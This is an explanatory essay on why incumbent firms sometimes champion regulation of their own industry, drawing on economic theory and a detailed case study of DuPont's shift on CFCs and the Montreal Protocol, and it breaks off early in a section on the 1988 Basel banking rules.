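# Why incumbent firms sometimes champion international regulation of their own industry

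## How a company can gain from a rule that binds it

Complying with regulation costs money, and companies usually oppose new rules. But some large companies have campaigned for rules that bind themselves, and a few have asked for those rules to apply across borders. Economists and political scientists have offered explanations for this behaviour for more than half a century. The subject has drawn new attention because developers of the most capable AI models have called for international oversight of their own industry.

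An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, usually with a large share of it. A firm or trade association champions regulation when it publicly campaigns for a rule binding its own industry. Yandle's 1983 magazine article *Bootleggers and Baptists* gives the early example of London's weavers, who obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to match the London standard, which they already met and weavers elsewhere did not. Among modern cases, Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, mention Facebook's requests for regulation and Hewlett-Packard's push for stricter environmental controls. They read Hewlett-Packard's push as an attempt to raise its rivals' costs.

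A firm can have good reason to campaign for a rule that raises its own compliance costs. Its profit also depends on the price it can charge and on who competes with it, and a rule can change both.

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways a dominant firm can hurt its competitors. In predatory pricing, the firm sells so cheaply that rivals leave, then raises its price. It loses money at first, faster than its smaller rivals do, and may never earn it back. If the firm can raise its rivals' costs instead, they cut their output at once, and the firm can charge more or sell more without waiting for any of them to leave the market. Boycotts, exclusive contracts and industry-wide wage deals can all raise rivals' costs, and so can regulation. The paper notes that a compulsory product standard may shut out rivals while being "virtually costless"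 to the dominant firm.

A company gains from a rule that binds it if, at its current output, the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its average cost (total cost divided by units sold).

Suppose a rule costs every firm a fixed $10 million for testing and paperwork. An incumbent sells 100 million units and an entrant sells 5 million. Suppose also that the price rises by $0.50 and neither firm's sales change.

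| | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 million | 5 million |
| Extra revenue | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| Compliance cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Compliance cost per unit | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| Change in profit | +$40 million | −$7.5 million |

A firm gains from the rule if it sells more than 20 million units and loses if it sells fewer. Economists call the resulting protection for established firms "entrenchment."

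The $0.50 is the weak point in the example, because a fixed cost does not change what it costs to make one more unit, so the firms that stay in the market have no direct reason to charge more. The price rises if some small firms quit, or if newcomers who would have entered stay away. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, worked out when this is enough for the firm that pushed the cost up to profit. Suppose three firms each earn $9 million a year before fixed costs of $8 million, and each would earn $16 million if there were only two. A rule that raises fixed costs to $9 million for every firm, including the one that championed it, wipes out all three firms' profits. One firm leaves, and the remaining two each make $7 million after fixed costs, up from $1 million before the rule.

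Hviid and Olczak show that a similar result holds in most standard models of competition among a few firms, as long as the firm championing the rule is not the one that leaves the market. Consumers pay for it through higher prices. But if no firm leaves and the rule deters no new entrants, the price may not change, and the incumbent in the table is $10 million poorer. A heavy fixed cost alone is therefore weak evidence that a large firm stands to gain.

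Other rules add to the cost of each unit, as a compulsory safety part does, and then prices respond directly. In Salop and Scheffman's model of one dominant firm and many small rivals, the price that the dominant firm can charge for its current output rises by:

m ÷ (1 + d ÷ (f × s))

In this expression, m is the increase in the rivals' cost of making one more unit, and f is the rivals' share of total sales. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by d% and the rivals expand their output by s%. If the rivals have 20% of sales, d is 0.5 and s is 1, then a $1 increase in their costs raises the price by about 29 cents. The dominant firm gains from the rule if its own average cost rises by less than that. If the rivals have only 5% of sales, the price rises by about 9 cents. So a firm with nearly the whole market gains little from raising its remaining rivals' costs, though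 it may still gain a lot from keeping new ones out.

### Other ways a rule can pay

Many champions already obey the rule they campaign for. If the incumbent in the table has spent its $10 million because its home government required it, extending the same rule to other countries costs it close to nothing, while a foreign rival that has not yet complied pays the full amount. A price rise of only $0.05 would then bring the incumbent $5 million and leave a rival of the entrant's size $9.75 million worse off. Extending a rule the champion must already follow at home to its foreign rivals is standard export. Yandle (2008), in *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors*, makes the general point that a firm bears no new cost when it gets its own practices imposed on firms that operate differently. This holds only if the champion works to the home standard everywhere. A multinational that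 meets the rule in its home factories but not in its foreign ones would have to pay to upgrade the foreign ones.

DeSombre (1995), in *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment*, found this pattern behind 13 American laws that used or threatened import restrictions to make other countries adopt conservation measures. Industry had sometimes fought environmentalists over the original standard. Once it was in place, American firms bore a cost that their foreign competitors did not, so they joined the environmentalists in pressing for it abroad. A company can thus oppose a rule at home and champion it internationally a few years later, while still considering it just as costly.

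Patrin (2021), reviewing the legal scholar Anu Bradford's book on the spread of European Union rules, describes how multinationals adopt EU standards throughout their production and then press for similar rules in their home markets. Cato Institute's *Brussels Effect* describes American technology firms that first worried about the cost of the EU's data protection law, then lobbied Congress to use it as a template because competitors that sold only within the United States did not have to follow it.

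Firms do not always welcome a rule that their rivals escape. In a company survey for the Centre for European Policy's *Brussels Defect Instead of Brussels Effect*, more than two-thirds of firms applied EU product standards outside the EU, and 70% considered this a disadvantage. They were more likely to see an advantage in EU rules on production processes, which some regarded as a chance to level the playing field. A firm that bears a cost its rivals avoid can try to get the rule either extended to them or weakened, and the theory does not guarantee that it will try to extend it.

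A rule can also create a market for substitutes. If regulators restrict one product, customers need another, and the firm that makes the replacement gains even if it loses sales of the old product. Rules on coal plants help producers of wind, solar and gas power. The details of a rule can also affect who benefits. The US Congress once required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, devices that clean the exhaust gas, even where a station could have met the clean-air target by burning low-sulphur coal. Yandle points out in the 2008 paper that this removed the competition from low-sulphur coal.

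Pre-emption means backing a weaker, later or broader rule to displace a stricter one. Lawyers also use the word when a higher-level law overrides a lower-level one, which is often what the rule's champion wants. In 2009 American carmakers joined President Obama at the White House to endorse tighter fuel-economy standards. Susan Dudley, who had run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, suggests in Lancieri and colleagues' collection that the carmakers did so to fend off differing state rules and foreign competitors. A firm can gain from pre-emption even if prices don't change. If it expects a patchwork of state rules to cost it $30 million, a national rule that costs it $10 million saves it $20 million, though it may still think that having no rule would be best.

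Finally, a firm may want protection from a danger that it cannot afford to address alone. A company that pays for safety while its competitors do not has higher costs and may lose customers. A rule that binds everyone removes this disadvantage. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) discusses one such case, the American laws that compensated workers for industrial accidents. Lawsuits over injuries were expensive and unpredictable. When the National Association of Manufacturers surveyed 25,000 employers in 1910, 95% favoured automatic compensation, but few had the resources to set up a scheme privately. The association endorsed legislation, and compensation laws spread rapidly through the states from that year.

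This motive can be hard to distinguish from a wish to burden competitors. In Lancieri and colleagues' collection, Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the same White House office after Dudley, imagines airlines that already protect their passengers well and want a law requiring every airline to do so. The law would stop less generous airlines from undercutting them on price. It might also leave the public better off, but Sunstein argues that only a cost-benefit analysis could show whether it would.

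### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He said industries want four things from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers, for example, want to suppress margarine) and help in fixing prices.

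Stigler's best illustration of why an industry might prefer rules to cash is the American limits on oil imports. The limits cost the public about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive. Refiners did not ask for the cash because new refiners would have set up in business to claim a share of it. Import quotas went to the existing refiners, and newcomers could not reduce their share. Stigler argued that voters put up with such arrangements because each consumer loses too little to bother finding out, while a few producers have enough at stake to organise.

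Other writers called Stigler's idea regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. The idea remains popular in discussions of technology law. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for particular technologies, including AI, tend to entrench incumbents because the largest firms help write the rules meant to constrain them.

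Stigler argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import programme, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. A large company that asks for regulation therefore cannot be sure of getting the rule it wants.

In 1976 Yandle joined a White House council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and some feared that the economists would succeed in getting rid of them. His 1983 explanation, "Bootleggers and Baptists", is named after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down legal competitors for the day. The Baptists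 give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, while the bootleggers have money at stake. The two groups need not meet or like each other. A firm that champions regulation may therefore have sincere allies without being sincere itself, and the fact that it profits does not make those allies wrong.

Sunstein calls Stigler's claim false as a general rule, and lists federal regulations that nobody could sensibly describe as acquired by an industry. One is the 2014 requirement for rear-view cameras in new cars, which carmakers strenuously opposed and officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. Sam Peltzman, an economist far more sympathetic to Stigler, concedes in the same collection that industries often, perhaps mainly, resist new regulation. In his account, their influence comes later, when agencies decide what the rules mean in practice.

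Stigler held that one should deduce a law's intended effects from its actual effects. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter objects that even a perfectly neutral regulator can end up favouring older firms. The regulator has more data on them, so it is less uncertain about their new products and can decide on them faster. The established companies that stood to benefit most from the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fought both laws hard. If Carpenter is right, the fact that a rule helped incumbents is very weak evidence of why the rule exists.

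Capture theory seems to explain occupational licences, controls on entry and price-fixing best, the cases Stigler mostly had in mind, and rules on health, safety and the environment less well. Even for controls on entry and prices, it does not easily explain why, in the 1970s and early 1980s, the United States abolished many of those that had supposedly protected incumbents in trucking and air travel.

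### What changes when the rule is international

A national rule doesn't bind foreign producers, so if it raises domestic producers' costs, importers can undercut them, and governments know this. Hacker and Pierson describe how American states before the 1930s held back from social legislation for fear that local firms would lose out to competitors in other states or move away. Capital moves less easily between countries than between states, but the worry is the same, and an agreement that binds every government removes it. Such an agreement also gives an advantage to whoever was going to comply anyway. Johnston (2014) argues in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* that older American industrial states already moving towards regulating air pollution gained a competitive edge when federal minimum standards bound less developed states as well.

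A single international rule can also replace many conflicting national ones. If 20 countries each demand a separate $10 million compliance programme, a firm selling in all of them pays $200 million, and a common standard could cut that to $10 million. A small exporter may need the common standard more than an incumbent does, since the cost of 20 separate programmes would keep it out of most markets. International harmonisation can therefore make incumbents less entrenched, depending on which rules it replaces.

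*Unilateral Corporate Regulation* argues that large economies can and do impose their own rules on international firms without a treaty, and that scholars who call for multilateral agreements tend to overlook this. Stevis, in a 2001 review of a later book by DeSombre, reports that American efforts to spread environmental rules succeeded where the United States had market power over the other country and could credibly threaten sanctions. Efforts to protect the ozone layer did best, while attempts to persuade other countries to regulate tuna fishing in their own waters failed.

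Negotiating a treaty can take years, and each government must then ratify it, pass its own laws and enforce them. A firm that already pays to comply with a strict rule at home loses from every year of delay, and gains nothing if foreign governments sign the treaty and then ignore it. But a firm trying to prevent a national law may be content with slow talks and weak enforcement, because it can cite the talks as a reason for its own government to wait. Two companies can therefore make the same public request for global rules while hoping for opposite results. This is one reason to look at what each does about inspections and penalties, and at any costs it accepts in the meantime.

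### Motive, beneficiaries and danger

Arguments about champions tend to run together three questions that need separate evidence:

- Why did the firm support the rule?
- Whom did the rule favour?
- Did the danger fall?

Whether a company supports a rule, whether the rule favours it and whether the rule does good are separate questions, and almost any combination of answers is possible. The drug companies in Carpenter's example opposed laws that favoured them. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that rules can do good on balance and still weaken competition. His examples are drug approval, which costs large firms less, relative to their size, than small innovators, and the American banking reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to close. Whether a company champions a rule selfishly or sincerely also doesn't determine whether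 the rule is useful.

Risk reduction here means a measurable fall in the danger a rule addresses, whatever the motive of the company that championed it. Judging it requires measuring the danger and having some idea of what would have happened without the rule, because a law can pass without making anyone safer. American regulators, for example, once required catalytic converters on cars to cut emissions, but the converters worked only with unleaded petrol, which cost more. Yandle recalls that drivers ruined the converters by filling up with cheaper leaded petrol, and concludes that slightly modified engines would have left the air cleaner.

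Motive is the hardest of the three to establish, because companies respond to what they think is coming. Hacker and Pierson distinguish a firm's genuine preference from an "induced" or "strategic" one, meaning the best it believes it can get in the circumstances. If possible rules were placed on a scale from 0, no rule at all, to 10, the strictest, a company would prefer 0. But if a scandal leaves legislators choosing between 5 and 8, the company will support 5. It may testify for 5, help to draft it and celebrate when it passes. Anyone who looks only at that final choice will think the company got its way, although the result is far from the 0 it wanted. It is more revealing to ask why 0 was no longer on the agenda and who removed it.

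To find a firm's first choice, then, one has to look at what it said and did before the rule seemed likely, because its later statements are a poor guide. Many American employers fought the Social Security Act of 1935 but later accepted it, and historians have been tempted to read that acceptance back into the original debate. Hacker and Pierson give several reasons why business attitudes can soften once a law is in force. Employers may see no prospect of repeal or may have got the law adjusted during implementation, and some really do change their minds. The population of firms also changes, as companies hurt by the law shrink or close and those it suits expand. After a decade or two, an industry may support a rule largely because the firms that opposed it have gone.

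## DuPont and the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic compounds that researchers at General Motors discovered in the 1920s. The American chemical company DuPont sold them as refrigerants from the 1930s under the name Freon. CFCs do not burn, have low toxicity and were cheap to make, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and for cleaning electronic parts. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, governments agreed to halve CFC production, and they later agreed to end it. DuPont made more CFCs than any other company and had resisted restrictions for over a decade. A year before the treaty it endorsed international limits, and six months after the treaty it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

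### Twelve years of resistance

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which converts ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer filters out much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer would expose people and wildlife to more of it.

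DuPont then owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, trace the company's position from 1974 to 1991, partly with the help of DuPont officials. At first, DuPont and other producers spent $3–5 million on academic research into the theory, and DuPont urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results.

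DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if scientists proved them harmful. *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (2019) dates the promise to 1974. *Du Pont*, an undated briefing by critics of the company, quotes a June 1975 newspaper advertisement that repeated the promise, and a trade magazine from two weeks later in which DuPont's chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale". The promise did not specify how much evidence would be enough, so DuPont could decide when the condition was met.

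DuPont supported some environmental laws but was much less willing to accept rules aimed at its own products. Irving Shapiro, who became chairman in 1974, thought the industry's habit of fighting environmental bills was counterproductive. DuPont worked with Congress on a 1976 law that required companies to test new chemicals, and in 1980 it broke with its trade association to support a law that made companies pay for cleaning up hazardous waste sites.

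American consumers turned against CFC sprays before Congress or regulators had reached a decision. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large consumer goods company, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and others followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and federal agencies then proposed phasing out all nonessential ones. European governments rejected this approach, so European producers kept selling CFCs to spray-can makers. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and its domestic rivals lost 20% of the global market because of the American ban. The ban also left them with idle plants, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation.

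In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the restrictions to other uses of CFCs and eventually banning them. To resist, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of producers and users. The threat soon faded anyway. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the likely ozone loss to 2–4%, from the 10–15% that scientists had previously expected, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules.

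According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes, on which it had spent about $70 million in the second half of the 1970s. Its chemists had identified several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, a later chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" on price. As long as CFCs stayed legal, few customers had a reason to pay more for a substitute.

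### From a freeze to a phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Atmospheric scientists had predicted a slow decline, and neither the speed nor the size of the loss matched their models. They disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or some natural process was responsible. Environmental groups called for immediate cuts in the spring of 1986, before scientists had settled the question. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up.

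That June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, reviewed the evidence. The main change was in the sales figures. Refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for lost spray-can sales, and DuPont expected CFC use to keep growing by several per cent a year. At that rate, almost every scenario they modelled ended in significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should stay at its existing level, and senior management agreed. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 the Alliance announced its support for international limits, and DuPont followed.

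The EPA and environmental groups pressed for a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in developing substitutes. They accepted limits only if output could still grow somewhat, and the French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. DuPont would support the treaty only if American officials assured it that no provision would give the Europeans a competitive advantage.

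The treaty that governments signed in September 1987 cut production of five CFCs by half over about ten years and covered three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. It left out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), similar chemicals that do less damage to ozone and that the chemical industry hoped to sell in place of CFCs.

DuPont supported the treaty but maintained that the science justified a limit but no immediate reduction. It told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". On 4 March 1988 Heckert wrote to senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, published measurements showing that ozone had already fallen by 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only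 member from industry. Within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production entirely by a target date of around 2000, a step no treaty required until 1990.

### What DuPont stood to gain

DuPont could afford to stop selling CFCs, which made up only 2% of its revenue in 1987. Falkner notes that their profit margins were below average, especially after the American spray-can business collapsed. DuPont had to offer large customers substantial discounts.

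The substitutes were likely to be more profitable than CFCs. DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs. Each needed a complicated manufacturing process and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, which few companies could manage, so there would be less competition. Customers would probably accept the higher price because refrigerant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But only governments could create demand for the substitutes, by restricting CFCs.

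Joseph Glas, who ran DuPont's Freon division, was open about this. The critics' briefing quotes him as saying that the world bought $3 billion of CFCs, that 70% of this was about to be "regulated out of existence" and that the result was "a tremendous market potential". On those figures, $2.1 billion of sales would disappear. If customers replaced only a third of that volume, at five times the price, they would spend $3.5 billion. This is revenue, and the substitutes cost more to make, but it shows how producers could sell much less and still make more money.

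Some observers attribute the change to patents. Mostafa Tolba, who had headed the UN Environment Programme during the negotiations, said in 1990 that the industry supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and companies could now market more profitable compounds. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had played no part. The dates support the officials on this point. American patents then lasted 17 years, so any on the original 1930s refrigerants had expired long before 1986. Their expiry may help explain why CFCs had become a cheap commodity, but it does not explain why DuPont changed its mind when it did. Tolba's other reason, that new compounds offered better margins, matches Maxwell and Briscoe's explanation and does not depend on when the old patents expired.

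### Why the company changed its mind

The commercial opportunity in substitutes explains why DuPont found limits on CFCs tolerable, even attractive, once they looked likely, but it explains less well why the company stopped resisting them. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont backed a ban because it expected a significant competitive advantage in substitutes. Consistent with this, DuPont revived its substitutes research in 1986, before the treaty existed. But the same economics had held since the late 1970s. CFCs were already a poor business then, and DuPont had identified possible replacements and knew that only regulation could create a market for them. If that market had been driving its policy, DuPont could have asked for regulation in 1980. Instead it organised an alliance to prevent regulation and then stopped the research.

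The threat of American rules fits the timing better. DuPont acted after Steed and Fay concluded that strict domestic regulation was coming, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that its officials preferred a watered-down treaty to a stricter national law. In its 1987 statement about "no immediate crisis", DuPont objected to "unilateral" regulation, which was consistent with its support for a treaty at the time. A company trying to pre-empt American rules with milder international ones would say this. After the experience with spray cans, DuPont also had good reason to want any rule to bind the Europeans.

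DuPont said it followed the science. Glas wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* in 1988 that the company's position had evolved with the best available scientific information. Another official told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the phase-out decision. The events of March 1988 are the best evidence for this account. DuPont decided on the phase-out within days of new measurements, and the decision went further than the treaty it had just supported, which pre-emption does not easily explain.

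DuPont's earlier statements also show some consistency. In 1979 it stressed that nobody had detected any ozone depletion and that all the figures were projections. If its standard was measured rather than predicted loss, the panel's report met it. But DuPont did not apply that standard in 1986, when it accepted model projections as grounds for a global cap even though scientists still disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic hole. It had dismissed such projections for years, and began to accept them in the same months that it came to expect regulation.

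Heckert's letter is harder to interpret. DuPont was still arguing against deep cuts less than two weeks before the panel reported, which makes it less plausible that the company had long planned to leave the CFC business. The letter is also awkward for DuPont because one of its scientists, McFarland, sat on the panel and could have told Heckert what it had found. But McFarland may have kept the findings confidential, in which case Heckert wrote in good faith.

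The 1988 announcement mattered less if DuPont had already decided to stop making CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe think management had effectively chosen to leave CFCs in 1986 and that the panel's report only sped up the exit. An executive at the British producer ICI said at the time that CFCs were clearly on the way out anyway. Falkner disagrees, pointing out that in 1987 the producers did not accept that a complete phase-out was economically or technically feasible. Falkner also argues that the report did not force any particular response, and most user industries kept defending the existing treaty after the report appeared. DuPont's decision therefore changed the politics in a way the science alone had not.

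The letter supports Falkner, at least about the pace of change. But DuPont was still making strategic calculations in 1988. Its officials expected the findings to bring stricter rules soon, and the vice-president for external affairs argued that if DuPont hesitated, another producer would announce first and get the credit.

The most likely explanation combines all three. DuPont accepted limits in 1986 because of the threat of regulation, substitutes made those limits affordable, and in 1988 new evidence pushed the company further than it had planned to go. Because DuPont accepted limits before that evidence appeared, its claim to have simply followed the science is hard to reconcile with the record. Its conduct before 1986 also doesn't fit a purely commercial plan well.

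### How the substitutes shaped the treaty

Falkner focuses less on why DuPont changed its mind than on the "technological power" that large firms had once a treaty existed. Governments could set a deadline for ending CFCs only if they believed that replacements would be ready, and they never seriously considered developing replacements themselves. Companies therefore influenced which deadlines looked realistic by choosing what to invest in. Industry experts also sat on the UN panel that advised governments on feasibility.

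This power worked in favour of a faster CFC phase-out. DuPont spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, and producers pooled their toxicity testing. In 1989 the UN panel concluded that countries could cut use of the five CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. At the same time, the producers had begun to invest heavily in HCFCs and wanted to sell them for as long as possible. The revisions of the treaty reflect both interests:

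| Meeting | Deadline for ending CFCs in industrialised countries | Treatment of HCFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | None (production halved over about ten years) | Not covered |
| London, 1990 | 2000 | Voluntary end by 2040, or 2020 if possible |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 1996 for most | End by 2020, but 2030 for air conditioning in large buildings |
| Vienna, 1995 | No change | End by 2020, plus ten years for servicing existing equipment |

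DuPont soon lost its lead. In April 1989 the German company Hoechst set itself a target of 1995, and at the London meeting European governments proposed 1997 as the global deadline. DuPont doubted that this was possible, but by 1991 its executives were urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out. By then new atmospheric measurements had appeared, and DuPont had been due to start commercial production of HFC-134a, its main long-term replacement for CFCs in refrigeration, at the end of 1990. Science and commercial interest again both favored faster action, so this episode does little to show which one moved DuPont.

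Customers limited the market for the producers' substitutes by finding other ways to replace CFCs. European spray-can makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs and harmless to ozone. Electronics firms, which had insisted they could not do without the solvent CFC-113, found ways to clean circuit boards without it or to skip the cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, while the chemical companies were still looking for a replacement to sell.

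In refrigeration the chemical companies kept more control, because they worked closely with the appliance makers. Greenpeace had to persuade a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons as the refrigerant. Within a few years, hydrocarbon refrigerators had 90% of the German household market. American safety rules effectively kept them out of the United States, where manufacturers had already committed to HFC-134a.

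DuPont's plan to stop making CFCs in 1994 was a problem for American carmakers. They meant to start introducing CFC-free air conditioning that same year, and some 140 million cars on the road still needed CFCs for servicing. The US government, which had pressed for an early phase-out, had to ask DuPont to continue production for another year.

### Who gained from the treaty

Maxwell and Briscoe describe the large chemical companies as joint winners. Each planned to specialise in particular compounds, which would limit competition among them. Small producers lost, especially those in developing countries, because they could not make the substitutes. At the London meeting, developing countries obtained a fund to help pay for conversion and a promise of easier access to technology, but the industrialised countries refused to make licensing compulsory, and to that extent the treaty entrenched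 the incumbents.

DuPont's gains were smaller than it had hoped. When electronics firms switched away from CFCs, DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress also taxed away some of the extra revenue from selling scarce CFCs. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40% of the future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, but in 1990 Congress restricted them too and scheduled an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used.

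Falkner concludes that the CFC industry never had a "win-win solution" available. The producers lost a profitable niche and spent heavily to replace it. This conclusion seems to conflict with Maxwell and Briscoe's, partly because they make different comparisons. DuPont was probably worse off than if nobody had ever connected CFCs with ozone, but it probably did well compared with the prospect it faced in 1986, a strict American ban that left European producers alone.

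### The next replacement

HCFCs still destroy some ozone, so they could only be a temporary solution. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. This was known by 1997, when Maxwell and Briscoe noted that some car executives worried about HFC-134a for that reason.

DuPont defended each generation of chemicals when it had little else to offer and accepted restrictions later. In 1990 it urged Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could replace HCFCs in the near term. By 2007 it supported a faster phase-out of HCFCs in both rich and developing countries, since alternatives now existed for virtually every use (*Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*, 2007). In that statement to Congress, McFarland proposed an American cap on the HFCs with the strongest warming effect.

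Fifteen months earlier, DuPont had announced that it had found replacements for HFC-134a, a refrigerant used in car air conditioning, with about 3% of its warming effect. A European Union law would ban HFC-134a from new car models starting in 2011, which guaranteed a market for a substitute. McFarland was open about DuPont's commercial interest, telling Congress that the company intended to do well for both its shareholders and the environment.

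Another of McFarland's requests shows how closely environmental and commercial interests could coincide. Plants that make HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a by-product with 11,700 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, let older plants in developing countries earn credits for destroying HFC-23, and China wanted newer plants to qualify as well. McFarland objected that companies might then build factories mainly to earn the credits. The environmental argument was sound, since the credits were worth more than the HCFC-22. Refusing credits to newer plants would also have denied DuPont's foreign competitors a subsidy.

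In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs worldwide. DuPont had called for an American cap nine years earlier, after finding a replacement and with European restrictions already on the way. It had similarly come to support limits on CFCs in 1986, though it had resisted those for much longer.

### Whether the danger fell

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. Levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the levels before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The organization also co-sponsors a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every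 four years. The 2022 assessment, the latest to appear in full, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries kept to their current policies.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to recovery because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American oceans and atmosphere agency, blamed an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, and said long-term recovery was still on track. A NASA-affiliated scientist estimated that the hole, which averaged 25 million square kilometres, would have been up to 3.5 million larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had stayed at their 2000 level.

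The ozone layer could recover more slowly than the 2022 dates imply. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that emissions from these uses are delaying recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that such emissions and space debris could delay it by up to a decade.

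The effect on the climate is more mixed. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so phasing them out avoided much warming, but the HFCs that replaced them offset some of that benefit. World production of HFCs peaked only in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The 2022 assessment estimated that the Kigali Amendment would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Reported emissions of HFC-23 still do not match the amounts scientists observe in the atmosphere, and in November 2026 governments asked for further analysis of the gap.

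DuPont deserves some of the credit for the fall in ozone-depleting chemicals, more for its 1988 announcement than for its position in 1986. The EPA calculated that chlorine would have kept accumulating under either a freeze at 1986 levels or the 50% cut in the original treaty. Later revisions to the treaty brought about the fall. DuPont's announcement made the first revision easier to negotiate, but its lobbying also helped keep HCFCs on the market for longer.

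## American banks and the 1988 Basel capital rules

In 1987 DuPont objected to limits on CFCs that would bind American producers but not their foreign competitors. American banks had made a similar complaint a few years earlier, when Congress wanted them to hold more capital. Their complaint helped to produce the Basel Accord of 1988, the first international agreement on how much capital large banks must hold. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, then all from rich countries, wrote the accord and later its two successors, Basel II and Basel III. American banks never asked for the original requirement, though they helped make it international. Large banks did campaign for Basel II, because they wanted to be allowed to hold less capital.

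### What capital costs a bank

A bank's capital is mostly money that belongs to its shareholders. Suppose a bank has made $100 of loans, using $92 from depositors and other lenders and $8 of capital. It can lose up to $8 on the loans and still repay the $92. Governments require capital partly because they insure deposits and tend to rescue large banks. Oatley explains in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* that this safety net encourages risky lending at high interest rates. The bank keeps the profit if the borrower repays, but the public bears much of the loss if the borrower defaults.

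Banks generally prefer debt to capital because it is cheaper. *From failure to failure* (Lall 2012) attributes the lower cost mainly to tax advantages and to the belief that governments will back a bank's debts. A bank that must hold more capital than its rivals therefore has to earn more on each loan.

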